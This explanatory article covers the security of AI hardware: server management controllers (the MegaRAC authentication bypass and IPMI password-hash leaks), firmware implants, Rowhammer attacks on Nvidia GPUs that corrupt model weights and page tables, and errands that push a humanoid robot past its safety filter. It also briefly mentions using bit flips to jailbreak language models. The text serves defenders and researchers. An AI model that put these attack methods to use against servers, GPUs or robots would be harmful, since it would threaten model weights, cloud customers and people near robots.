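# Securing the hardware behind AI: data centres, AI-run equipment and robots

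## The hardware that runs AI and who can attack it

Securing AI hardware means protecting the physical machines that train and run artificial intelligence: processors and their memory, the small controllers that manage servers, power and cooling equipment, and the bodies of robots. This overlaps with ordinary computer security, but many of the problems occur beneath the operating system, where most monitoring tools do not reach, or outside the computer, in a chiller or a motor. The machines are also targets because they store AI models. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

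### A question on its way through a data centre

When someone types a question into a chatbot, it travels over the internet to a data centre. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes an "AI gateway" at the entrance that filters requests, tracks how much each customer uses and routes the work to a suitable server.

Inside the server, GPUs do most of the arithmetic. They are processors that do many simple calculations at once. Fast links join the GPUs within a rack, and a high-speed network joins the racks, so that many chips can work as one machine. Each GPU shares a package with high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that hold the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the GPU often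 has to read the weights and the cache again. The weights therefore stay in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service, and a flaw that lets an outsider read or change that memory could expose or alter the model.

Storage systems hold more copies of the model. During a long training run, the system regularly saves a checkpoint so that the run can resume after a breakdown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, which makes the backup system as sensitive as the GPUs.

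The server's motherboard carries a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). Staff can use it to switch the server on and off, open a remote console, change hardware settings and install firmware. According to InfoQ (2026), this works even when the main operating system is down. The BMC also reports temperature, power draw and fan speed. It normally uses a separate network from the one that carries users' questions. Operators manage thousands of machines over this network, so an intruder on it may be able to move across a whole cluster. The first case below covers flaws in BMCs.

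A separate set of computers, which engineers call operational technology (OT), runs the pumps, chillers and power switches around this hardware. In a ranking of risks reported in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, Lava Labs stresses how sensitive dense GPU clusters are to heat and how much further a cooling failure spreads in them. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building and its OT to a separate NIST effort. That division is sensible for a standards body, but an attack can involve both the computing hardware and the building's OT.

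### The same journey through a robot

Humanoid robots contain similar parts in a single body. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security firm Alias Robotics took apart a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, and described its components in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). Behind the chest plate is a main board with an eight-core processor, memory, storage and a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module. The motor drivers, the circuits that turn commands into current, also connect to this board.

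Such a robot receives orders by voice or from a phone app over a wireless link. Software on the onboard computer combines the order with data from the camera and joint sensors, estimates the robot's posture and works out the next movement. The motor drivers carry out the movement, the joint sensors report the new position, and the loop starts again. In the G1, this loop coordinates 43 degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its joints can move.

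The G1 also keeps persistent connections to outside servers, including for software updates. Mayoral-Vilches found it sending audio, images and movement data over such connections without the user's explicit consent. A person who buys the robot therefore also relies on the security of its maker's cloud.

Most of the weak points lie where one part hands data to another. In *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security, Surve and colleagues (2025) identified 39 distinct attack vectors and found them clustered at these interfaces. They argue that this reflects how humanoids are built, rather than where researchers happened to look.

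### Why firmware outlasts a reinstallation

Firmware is software, stored on a device, that starts the device and controls its hardware at a level below the operating system. In a server, the BMC, network cards, GPUs, storage controllers and motherboard each have their own firmware. On a modern server, the motherboard's firmware usually follows a standard called UEFI. This firmware runs first when the power comes on, starts the other components and then loads the operating system.

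That order of events explains why an infection can be so hard to remove. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the disk but not the flash chip on the motherboard, where the UEFI firmware is stored. At the next start, that firmware runs before the clean system, with higher privileges, and can tamper with it as it loads. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an implant in this firmware can survive even a new hard drive. Some UEFI malware, however, sits in a start-up partition on the disk, and replacing the disk removes it. An attacker who controls the BMC can also reinfect the machine, because the BMC can install firmware itself.

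Attackers have done this outside the laboratory. In 2018 the security company ESET reported LoJax as the first UEFI rootkit (malware built to stay hidden) found in the wild, a report cited in *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025). *Peacock* (2026) tested a monitoring system that helped to detect the main behaviours of LoJax and three other real-world specimens. The evidence for AI data centres is thinner. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a UEFI attack becomes feasible there when someone gains full control of a server, by renting the whole machine or breaking into its BMC, but they give no example of such an attack.

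The usual defence is a root of trust, a hardware component that checks firmware before it runs. The rest of the machine relies on those checks. Peacock adds attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about what ran during start-up and a remote server examines it. Both approaches reduce how much of the machine has to be trusted, but they help only if the remaining trusted part is secure.

### Five kinds of access

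RAND (2024), a US research organisation, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises these as ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. For hardware, how physically close an attacker can get is often more informative. Someone with modest skills and an hour beside an open server may be able to do things that a rich agency cannot do from another continent.

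A stranger on the network can reach only what the machine exposes: the public gateway, a management interface left open by mistake or, with a robot, a radio signal within range. The stranger can use the gateway alone to slow the service down, by sending questions that need unusually large amounts of computation, or to collect enough answers to train a cheaper imitation of the model.

Customers who share a machine start with more access than an outside attacker. Cloud companies rent out fractions of a GPU, and they also rent whole GPU servers to one unrelated customer after another. If the operator does not clear the memory between customers, the next one may be able to read what the last one left. A customer can also try to disturb memory that belongs to another customer on the same machine. Visitors to a hospital or restaurant are in a similar position with the robots meant to serve them.

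People who can touch the equipment, such as technicians, contractors and thieves, can attach a probe or swap a part. On the G1, opening the chest is enough to reach the main board. Some attacks require only being near the equipment. In a side-channel attack, someone measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study based partly on input from 21 experts, judges today's AI hardware "likely poorly defended" against side-channel attacks. This is expert opinion rather than measurement. One reason, according to the study, is that chip makers keep their designs secret, so outsiders struggle to test them.

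Suppliers, or someone who has infiltrated them, can tamper with a chip, cable or cooling unit before installation and later use firmware updates to gain access. IAPS considers components made in China especially risky but says products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Buyers have limited power to demand better terms because few companies sell the hardware that AI needs.

A state able to use force can try to gain any of these positions by hacking, recruiting staff or pressuring a supplier. It can also destroy the building, which encryption cannot prevent. Drones struck data centres in 2026. RAND's highest protection level, Security Level 5, is meant to defend against the most capable states.

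An attacker can move from one of these positions to another. A stranger who takes over a BMC from the internet gains much of the access that a technician at the rack would have, which is a large part of why BMC flaws matter.

### Four kinds of harm

Policy papers discuss the theft of model weights more than any other harm. RAND reasons that a thief avoids nearly all of the expense of a model, because training it costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. The size of a leading model's weights, which fill terabytes, helps defenders because nobody can memorise them and a transfer that large is hard to hide.

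Silent corruption means that a machine keeps working but gives wrong results. It can happen without an attacker, because some defective chips pass the factory's tests and later make arithmetic mistakes that trigger no alarm. An attacker can cause the same kind of damage by flipping bits in a model's weights or altering a checkpoint. An operator may be unable to tell sabotage from a bad chip by looking at the output alone, or even notice that anything is wrong.

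Loss of service is easier to see. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centres so large that some hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour, and where one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. An attacker may therefore not have to break much. But operators already keep checkpoints and spare machines for ordinary failures, and these also help against sabotage unless the whole site goes down.

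The fourth harm is hijacked physical motion, where an attacker takes control of a robot or other software-controlled equipment, such as a pump or circuit breaker. This can injure people directly, and restoring a backup does not undo the harm.

### Security and safety

Security concerns adversaries, while safety concerns accidents. A safety engineer can accept a dangerous combination of events if it is rare enough, but rarity is poor protection against an adversary, who can search for the combination and bring it about. The US and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) draw a related distinction in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written with seven partner agencies. They reserve "safety" for physical harm to people or property, and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

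In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a humanoid robot's safety filter, the software between its main controller and its motors. The controller proposes a movement, u_ref. The filter tracks a number φ, which is positive when the robot is in an unsafe state, such as being too close to an obstacle. When necessary, the filter replaces u_ref with the movement u that minimises the weighted squared distance ‖u − u_ref‖² while keeping the rate of change of φ below a set limit. The rate stays below that limit whenever such a movement exists.

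But the calculation covers only the present step, so a robot can make a series of moves that each pass the filter and still end in a posture from which the filter can no longer prevent a collision. Bao and colleagues wrote a program that looks for errands leading to such postures. The robot completes its original task if left alone, but fails if it runs the extra errand first. The attacks succeeded against all seven filters they tested, in simulation and on a real Unitree G1, which collided while carrying out its tasks. The attacker needed no password or malware, only requests that any user could make. The experiment assumes that the robot accepts new errands in the middle of a job, and the hospital the researchers describe, with a bedside robot and a visitor asking for water, is imagined.

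### AI-controlled hardware, and three labels for evidence

"AI-controlled hardware" here means equipment whose physical state can be changed by software that learns or reasons. This excludes a boiler run by a thermostat, which follows a fixed rule, and equipment for which a model only recommends maintenance, because a person still has to do the work. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with systems that influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). Engineers have nonetheless connected language models to robots. An attacker may be able to change how any such system moves by changing what its model reads, without altering the firmware.

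From here on, three labels distinguish attacks and defences that have been used from those that have only been tested or proposed. "Seen in the field" means that someone has used the attack against a real target, or that the defence is in actual use. "Shown in a laboratory" covers experiments and staged demonstrations, including those on commercial products. "Proposed" means that nobody has yet shown the attack or defence working. The labels are adapted from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which has graded techniques since September 2025 as feasible, demonstrated or realized (MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025)). The laboratory label combines the first two grades, which separate academic research from realistic exercises. The "proposed" label has no ATLAS equivalent and is included here to cover draft standards and unbuilt defences.

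Attackers have used firmware implants since at least 2018, but in 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoid robots.

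## A remote flaw in server management chips

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* (March 2025) disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the firmware that the American company AMI supplies for the BMCs of many server brands. Anyone who could reach an affected BMC over a network could take it over without a password. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-54085 in the public register of software vulnerabilities and scored 10.0 out of 10 for severity. Attackers were using it by June.

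### What a BMC can do

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the server does and stays on after the server shuts down. According to *Lights Out*, by the security researcher HD Moore (2026), someone with a single BMC login can see the server's screen, use its keyboard and mouse, and start it from a disk image sent over the network, as well as control its power and update firmware.

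An attacker who controls a BMC can also get into the server's main operating system. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team examined AMI's BMC firmware, found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits. After taking over a BMC, the team used its remote console to change how the server started up, which gave them a command line on the server without any user's password. They also switched off Secure Boot, the feature that should allow only approved software to start, by writing to the motherboard's flash chip through the BMC. The server's disk was unencrypted. An intruder with the same access to a GPU server with an unencrypted disk could copy any model weights stored on it.

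Administrators reach a BMC mainly through IPMI, an older protocol, or Redfish, its web-based successor. On some servers the BMC has its own network port. On others it shares the server's ordinary port and is protected only by the access rules written for the server. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* describes how a configuration reset can then give the BMC a new address on whatever network the cable leads to, which may be the public internet.

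### How the flaw let callers skip the login

Redfish requests can reach a BMC by two routes. Administrators send them over the management network and have to log in. The server's operating system can send them over a link inside the case, and MegaRAC could accept those without a login, on the assumption that they came from the machine itself.

The firmware therefore had to determine which route a request had taken. It relied on an address in the request that the sender could set, so it treated an outsider who supplied the right address as the server's own operating system. It required no password in that case, so a stronger one would have made no difference. AMI's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the official record of the flaw, classes the error as "authentication bypass by spoofing".

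Eclypsium used the flaw to create a new administrator account on an HPE server running the newest firmware at the time. An attacker can then log in, and the activity looks like ordinary administration. An unexplained new account in the logs is one of the few visible signs.

Eclypsium's *BMC&C* had reported almost the same mistake in July 2023. That flaw, CVE-2023-34329, also let outside requests pass as internal ones. It scored 9.1 by itself, compared with 10.0 for the 2025 flaw. The 2023 flaw reached 10 only in combination with a second flaw, which let a caller on the internal link run their own code on the BMC.

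Eclypsium found that AMI's patch fixed the 2023 flaw, but it could not tell whether the new flaw came from an incomplete repair or from a change elsewhere in the code. Either way, the firmware still trusted an address that the caller could supply, and the patch had blocked only one way of faking it.

Attackers could have found both flaws themselves. The 2023 research started from AMI source code that had leaked online after a ransomware attack on Gigabyte, one of AMI's customers. Even without the leak, a skilled person could turn MegaRAC firmware back into readable code, because it is not encrypted.

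### Which servers, and what a hijacker could do to them

AMI sells to server makers, so one flaw in its code appears in many brands of server. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on one HPE model and one Asus model, and found it in an ASRock Rack device by reading the code. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* adds Lenovo to the list, and The Stack later added Gigabyte, NetApp, Siemens and Blackcore. Dell, Huawei and Nvidia also use AMI's BMC products, according to SecurityWeek, but that alone does not make their servers vulnerable. AMI lists only two ranges of versions as affected: 12.0 until the fix in 12.7, and 13.0 until the fix in 13.5.

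Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 possibly vulnerable BMCs on the public internet. Many more are on private networks, where Eclypsium rates the flaw only slightly less severe, at 9.4, because an attacker must first get onto a neighbouring network.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can watch an administrator's remote session and type into it, and security software on the server cannot distinguish those keystrokes from the administrator's. An attacker who wants to cause disruption can order the server to shut down every few seconds and lock staff out of the BMC. Reinstalling the operating system does not help, and staff can't use the BMC to recover the server as they normally would.

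The damage can also be permanent. An attacker can overwrite the firmware of the BMC or the motherboard so that the machine no longer starts, and Eclypsium warns that repairing a tampered BMC may take special tools and even soldering. An attacker might also destroy the processor by raising its voltage. In a laboratory, researchers cited by Eclypsium used software that already had high privileges on the server to feed 2.84 volts to processors rated for 1.52, destroying two Intel Xeons. Eclypsium reasons that somebody who controls the BMC from the network could do the same. The reasoning is sound, since the experiment worked through the BMC's firmware, but no one has publicly reported doing it through this flaw.

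### What is public about the attacks

When the flaw became public in March 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. On 25 June the US cyber agency, CISA (2025), added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation". It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a deadline of 16 July for federal agencies to apply the vendor's remedy or, if none existed, stop using the product.

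CISA's notice doesn't identify the victims or attackers, or give the number of break-ins. Halcyon's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Flaws in AMI, D-Link, and Fortinet Devices* describes the scale of the attacks and the people behind them as unknown, and Moore's August 2026 history of BMC attacks adds nothing on either point. The break-ins count as observed in real attacks, unlike the mass shutdowns and ruined processors, but CISA's listing could be based on only a handful of cases.

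Attackers had targeted BMCs before. Moore dates intrusions through HPE's controller, iLO, to 2017 and 2018, and a ransomware campaign to 2018. In 2021 researchers found iLOBleed, an implant that had been in iLO firmware since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command.

### The flaws of 2026

More serious flaws followed in 2026. In April Network World (2026) reported that Cisco had patched a mistake in how its BMC handled password changes, which let strangers gain administrator access. In July OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) described a flaw in Ironic, software that clouds use to set up physical servers. The flaw let a user with permission to deploy a server send commands to its BMC. The AI cloud company CoreWeave found a flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware that an attacker can exploit only with an administrator's login. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that the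 flaw could permanently compromise the controller and reports no known misuse.

An old weakness is more widespread than any of these. In the IPMI 2.0 login procedure, the BMC sends the caller a code computed from the account's password before the caller has proved their identity. The caller can then test passwords on their own hardware until one produces the same code, so the BMC records no failed logins. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet, of which 24,650 gave out such codes. Lava judged that someone could work out the password from about a third of the codes by using public word lists or knowledge of the makers' password formats.

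Even a unique factory password may not be enough. Supermicro's passwords consist of ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Its researchers recovered the passwords of two BMCs at an American company that rents out GPU servers. They went no further and told the company, which fixed the problem.

Lava also came across a ransom note on the login page of an exposed HPE controller, claiming that the server's data had been encrypted. Someone had certainly got in and changed the page, but the encryption is unconfirmed.

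Moore's team, which presented its research in August, unpacked 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, had language models search the code for weaknesses, and tested the promising ones on emulated and real machines. The models processed 38 billion tokens in a month. The team confirmed 123 flaws and recorded 396 failed experiments. Exploiting most of the flaws requires a login, but four chains of them let an attacker without one gain administrator rights.

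Moore then measured the share of remote management devices that an attacker could enter without a password or any cracking. Counting the new flaws raised that share from 2% to 23% on the public internet and from 8% to 29% in a sample of internal networks. Decoys set up to attract attackers may explain the difference between 23% and 29%. They made up about a fifth of the machines that answered on the internet, and Moore left them in the total. Without them, the internet figure would also be about 29%. Decoys may have inflated Lava's counts as well.

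The new flaws include critical OpenBMC login bypasses that runZero researcher todb (2026) disclosed on 15 September in *Lights Out*. OpenBMC is open-source firmware that Network World says Supermicro, Nvidia, Intel and Google use in some of their hardware. One of the flaws makes the BMC check a login against a default key in OpenBMC's public code instead of the user's password. Moving away from AMI would not have protected an operator from this kind of error.

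### Why AI clusters have more to lose

An office with twenty assorted servers might lose only a few to a MegaRAC attack, but AI clusters tend to consist of thousands of servers of the same model running the same firmware. An exploit that works on one of them probably works on all of them. Their BMCs also often share a management network. Eclypsium describes how an intruder could use one hijacked BMC to send a continuous restart command to every vulnerable BMC on the same part of that network. A backup site may not help if it uses the same model of server.

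Losing a fraction of the servers can be enough to stop a training run, and with so few suppliers, replacements may be expensive and slow to arrive. Network World reports that Moore found devices with about a million dollars' worth of GPUs attached that anyone could reach through a web login with no password. Repairs would add to the delay. If 2,000 servers each needed an hour of a technician's time, ten technicians working eight-hour days would need 25 days.

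Renting out whole servers adds a risk, because the customer controls the operating system and can attack the BMC from inside the machine. Eclypsium says its researchers showed in 2019 that a customer could leave altered BMC firmware on a rented server, and that it would still be there when the next customer rented the machine.

None of the 2026 disclosures describes an attack on an AI cluster through its BMCs. Eclypsium sells tools for securing firmware, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising the worst case. Internet scans also reveal little about the largest AI companies, whose management networks should not be visible from outside. But Lava's two GPU servers had current motherboards and belonged to a company that invited security testing, so the basic mistakes are not confined to old or neglected equipment.

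### Which defences would have worked

**Separate management networks** would have stopped an attacker on the internet. The operator puts the BMCs on their own network, with no route from outside, and staff must connect through a secured computer that checks their identity. Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, uses this approach. Its management networks are reachable only within each data centre, and it also disables the BMCs' default accounts and logs BMC activity.

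Separation would not have stopped an intruder who was already on the management network, or one who controlled the server's operating system and could exploit the flaw over the link inside the case. To contain such intruders, Moore advises giving each BMC its own network segment, so that a hijacked BMC cannot reach the others. Standards for sites that face state attackers extend this separation to the whole facility. Moore's first recommendation is to turn off IPMI and use only Redfish. That removes the password leak, which the IPMI specification requires and no patch can fix, but it would not have stopped attacks using CVE-2024-54085, which is a flaw in Redfish.

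**Patching** removed the flaw, so it would have stopped the attack wherever it came from. AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, 15 weeks before CISA reported exploitation, although nobody has said publicly when the attacks began. AMI gave the fix to the server makers, each maker built it into its own update, and operators then had to take machines out of service to install it. In an AI cluster that leaves GPUs idle, so an operator will usually prefer to update servers in batches or wait for a break between training runs. New servers may need the update too, since Eclypsium warns that new equipment usually ships with old firmware.

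Operators also have to install the patch before an intruder gets in. The iLOBleed implant faked firmware upgrades while remaining in place, so the firmware version that a tampered BMC reports proves little.

**Signed firmware** would only have limited the damage. The maker attaches a digital signature to each firmware file, and the BMC installs a file only if the signature matches a key it already holds. If that check was sound, an attacker who got in through CVE-2024-54085 could not have planted altered firmware. The attacker could still have cut the power or used the remote console, because genuine firmware lets an administrator do both.

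The check on firmware updates is often weak. Moore found that one vendor's BMC protected updates with only a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. Another vendor's BMC read the key for checking signatures from a file that an attacker could replace.

**A root of trust** extends the check to every start-up. Hardware that an attacker cannot rewrite verifies the first stage of the BMC's firmware. That stage verifies the next, and so on up to the server's own firmware and operating system. Cloudflare describes plans to verify the BMC this way before the server's UEFI firmware loads. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* explains that a server may need several such chains because parts such as disk controllers run their own firmware.

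A root of trust would also have let CVE-2024-54085 through, because the flawed code was AMI's genuine code and would have passed every check. It can help afterwards by stopping the BMC from starting firmware that an intruder has changed. Even then, it may take a while to detect the change, since a BMC restarts only when someone reboots it or cuts the mains power. A check at start-up also cannot detect what an intruder later does in the BMC's memory.

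**Recovery** restores a BMC or motherboard that will no longer start. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft of the standard SP 800-193, recommends protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any changes that occur, and recovering quickly and securely. In practice, the machine keeps a known good copy of its firmware where the running firmware cannot overwrite it. When a check fails, the machine verifies the copy's signature and restores its firmware from that copy. According to *Signed Recovery*, a guide to one implementation for UEFI firmware, the purpose is to prevent a permanent loss of service.

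Recovery could have replaced weeks of soldering with an automatic restart. The operator would then have had to patch the restored BMCs before reconnecting them, because a good copy of the firmware from before March 2025 contains the same flaw. Recovery would not have kept attackers out, and it cannot repair a processor destroyed by excess voltage.

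## Corrupting GPU memory with Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a way to change data in memory without writing to it. A program reads certain rows of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may hold another program's data or another customer's AI model. Researchers described the effect in ordinary computer memory in 2014. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto produced it on an Nvidia GPU, and Nvidia advised its customers to switch on error correction. In August 2026 the same team showed that error correction was not enough.

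The attacker has to run a program on the GPU, but can do so from an ordinary user account, without opening the machine or attaching anything to it. All the GPU attacks below are labelled "shown in a laboratory".

### How reading one row disturbs its neighbours

DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and GPUs, stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read anything in a row, the chip has to activate the whole row and copy it into a buffer shared by all the rows in the bank. Each activation makes a little charge leak from the capacitors in neighbouring rows.

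The cells also lose charge on their own, so the memory regularly refreshes every row by reading it and writing it back. In GDDR6, the memory on many Nvidia workstation cards, each row is refreshed at least once every 32 milliseconds. A Rowhammer attacker has to activate a row enough times to drain cells in the neighbouring rows before their next refresh. If a cell has lost too much charge by then, the chip misreads the bit, and the refresh writes the wrong value back at full strength.

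The number of activations required has fallen as memory has become denser. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites a minimum of 139,000 for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. On the Nvidia cards that the Toronto team tested later, the minimum was between 12,300 and 15,800. A bank on one of these cards can perform up to about 500,000 activations between refreshes, far more than an attacker needs.

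Memory makers responded with a defence called Target Row Refresh. The chip keeps a short list of rows that programs have activated often, and it gives the neighbours of those rows an extra refresh. The list has only 16 entries in the GDDR6 chips that the Toronto team studied, so an attacker can push the row used in the attack off the list by activating a couple of dozen decoy rows.

### Eight flipped bits

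GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds to answer a request, roughly four times as long as CPU memory, which limits how fast a simple program can hammer it. Lin and colleagues hammered from many threads at once, which raised the rate about fivefold. Nvidia also keeps secret which addresses belong to which rows, so the team worked out the layout by timing pairs of reads. Two addresses in different rows of the same bank take longer to read in turn, because the bank has to close one row before it can open the other.

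The next test was on an RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Hammering four banks, about 1% of the card's memory, flipped eight bits, with at least one in each bank.

Eight is a tiny number on a card that holds about 400 billion bits, but a single flip can ruin a model if it hits the right bit of a weight. Many models store their weights as 16-bit numbers. Such a number has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that together make a number *e*, and ten fraction bits that make a number *f*. Its value is normally

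(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, *s* and *f* are both 0 and *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary, since 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. If the first of those five bits flips, *e* becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^(30 − 15), or 32,768, which is 65,536 times its original value. A flip in the last fraction bit would have changed the weight only to about 0.5005.

The same thing can happen to nearly any weight, because every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and most weights in a trained model are well within that range. The GPU multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so one product that is 65,536 times too large outweighs all the others. Later layers then calculate with the wrong result.

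Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models. They assumed that two customers take turns using a cloud GPU, with both customers' data in its memory. The attacker looks for weak cells in their own part of the memory, then arranges for the victim's model to occupy those cells, and hammers again. A single flip reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%, depending on the model. In the worst case reported on the project's website, GPUHammer, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 categories.

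These models were fairly small and old, and the attacker could not choose where the weak cells were. The experiment also had error correction switched off.

### What error correction can and cannot repair

In July 2025, Nvidia urged customers to enable the missing protection, system-level ECC, which stores extra check bits with the data (The Hacker News, 2025). The Toronto team had found that ECC stopped GPUHammer.

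The ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a block of data and detects two. A simplified example shows why three are a problem. Suppose memory stores each bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one copy flips and the memory reads 0001, the original was almost certainly 0000, and the hardware can repair it. If two copies flip, 0011 is equally close to both valid patterns, so the hardware can only report an error. But if three copies flip, 0111 looks exactly like 1111 with one error. The hardware changes the remaining 0 to 1, records a successful correction and passes on the wrong value.

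Real ECC uses far less memory than storing four copies. The Toronto researchers later inferred from their experiments that Nvidia stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000, and makes AI models run up to 10% slower.

Some companies prefer to avoid ECC's overhead. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Customers could not switch ECC on in the cloud cards that the Toronto team rented for its August 2026 experiments. Advice to enable ECC helps those customers only if the provider follows it.

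### From damaged data to control of the machine

Until 2026, researchers had used flips on GPUs only to damage data, though Lin and colleagues cite an attack that used them to jailbreak language models, getting the models to answer requests they would normally refuse. In April 2026 three attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave the attacker control of the whole GPU memory and then of the host, the computer that contains the GPU.

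All three corrupt the GPU's page tables. A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, which a page table translates into physical ones. Nvidia's driver writes these tables and so determines which memory each program can reach. But the tables are stored in the GPU's memory, where Rowhammer can change them.

In GPUBreach, the attacker starts with a known weak cell and gets the driver to place one of the attacker's own page tables on top of it. The driver normally keeps page tables in 2 MB regions, away from users' data, but when the first region is full, it takes the next one from the same pool as everything else. Filling a region in the obvious way would have required about 256 GB of allocations, several times what the card holds, but GPUBreach does it with 1 GB.

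The attacker then hammers until a bit flip changes the physical address in a page table entry, so that one of the attacker's virtual addresses leads to a different page of memory. If that page contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data. They can then map their virtual addresses to any physical address, which lets them read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

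Lin and colleagues used this access to steal secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library and read a language model's weights from GPU memory. They also changed a single instruction in the Nvidia library that many AI programs use for matrix arithmetic, which cut model accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not have revealed this attack, because the weights had not changed.

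*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues at UNC Chapel Hill, Georgia Tech and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, points out that the 2025 experiment covered only one GPU. The researchers hammered the rows on both sides of the target and got 758 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 45 for GPUBreach and 18 for GeForge. GeForge, by Junpeng Wan and colleagues, corrupts the directory that points to the page tables. Tom's Hardware reports that it produced 202 flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a much cheaper gaming card.

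### The IOMMU

A GPU can read and write the host's main memory without going through the CPU, which speeds up large data transfers. Each entry in the GPU's page tables includes a field that determines whether an address refers to GPU memory or main memory. An attacker who controls the tables can therefore point an address at the operating system's data and change that data.

The IOMMU is a hardware unit that blocks devices such as the GPU from reaching parts of main memory that the operating system hasn't permitted them to use. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host only with the IOMMU off, so switching it on stops that step of both attacks. Many machines that run Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, leave the IOMMU off by default. Tom's Hardware wrongly writes that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled.

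GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on. Nvidia's driver runs on the CPU with high privileges and keeps some of its data in main memory that the GPU is allowed to write to. The attacker puts false values there, and the IOMMU allows this. The driver relies on those values and writes to parts of the operating system's memory that it should not change. The IOMMU cannot block the harmful write because it comes from the CPU. This gave the attacker a root shell, a command line with full control over the host.

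The IOMMU also does not protect the GPU's own memory. Even where it protects the host, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can read or alter another customer's model on the same card. For an AI company worried about its weights, this may be worse than a compromised host.

ECC was a better defence against these three attacks because it corrected the isolated bit flips they depended on. Sims warned in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow such attacks. This was reasonable, since researchers had already defeated ECC in ordinary computer memory, but in April nobody had yet done so on a GPU.

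### GPUThor

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) did so four months later in *GPUThor*. They started from the fact that the earlier attacks hammered weakly. GPUHammer activated the important row and each of its 23 decoys equally often, so it activated the important row only once per refresh interval, the roughly 1.9 microseconds between two refresh commands. That is about 17,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, not much more than the 12,300 at which the first cells flipped, so only the weakest cells were at risk.

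Attacks on ordinary computer memory had long activated the important row much more often than the decoys, but two features of GPUs made this difficult. The first was that a GPU merges repeated requests to save time, so when a group of threads running in step requests the same row several times, the memory activates it only once. The researchers found that requests remained separate when they came from different groups of threads and were for different parts of the row.

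The other obstacle was timing. Target Row Refresh seemed to act in only about one of every 72 refresh intervals, not in every one as earlier work had assumed, so the researchers could build a longer pattern of six intervals. The first five contain 40 activations of the important row along with decoys, and the sixth contains only decoys, to push that row off the chip's list. This gives the row up to 110,000 activations between refreshes, 6.6 times as many as before.

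They tried both patterns on four workstation cards, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank with ECC off:

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
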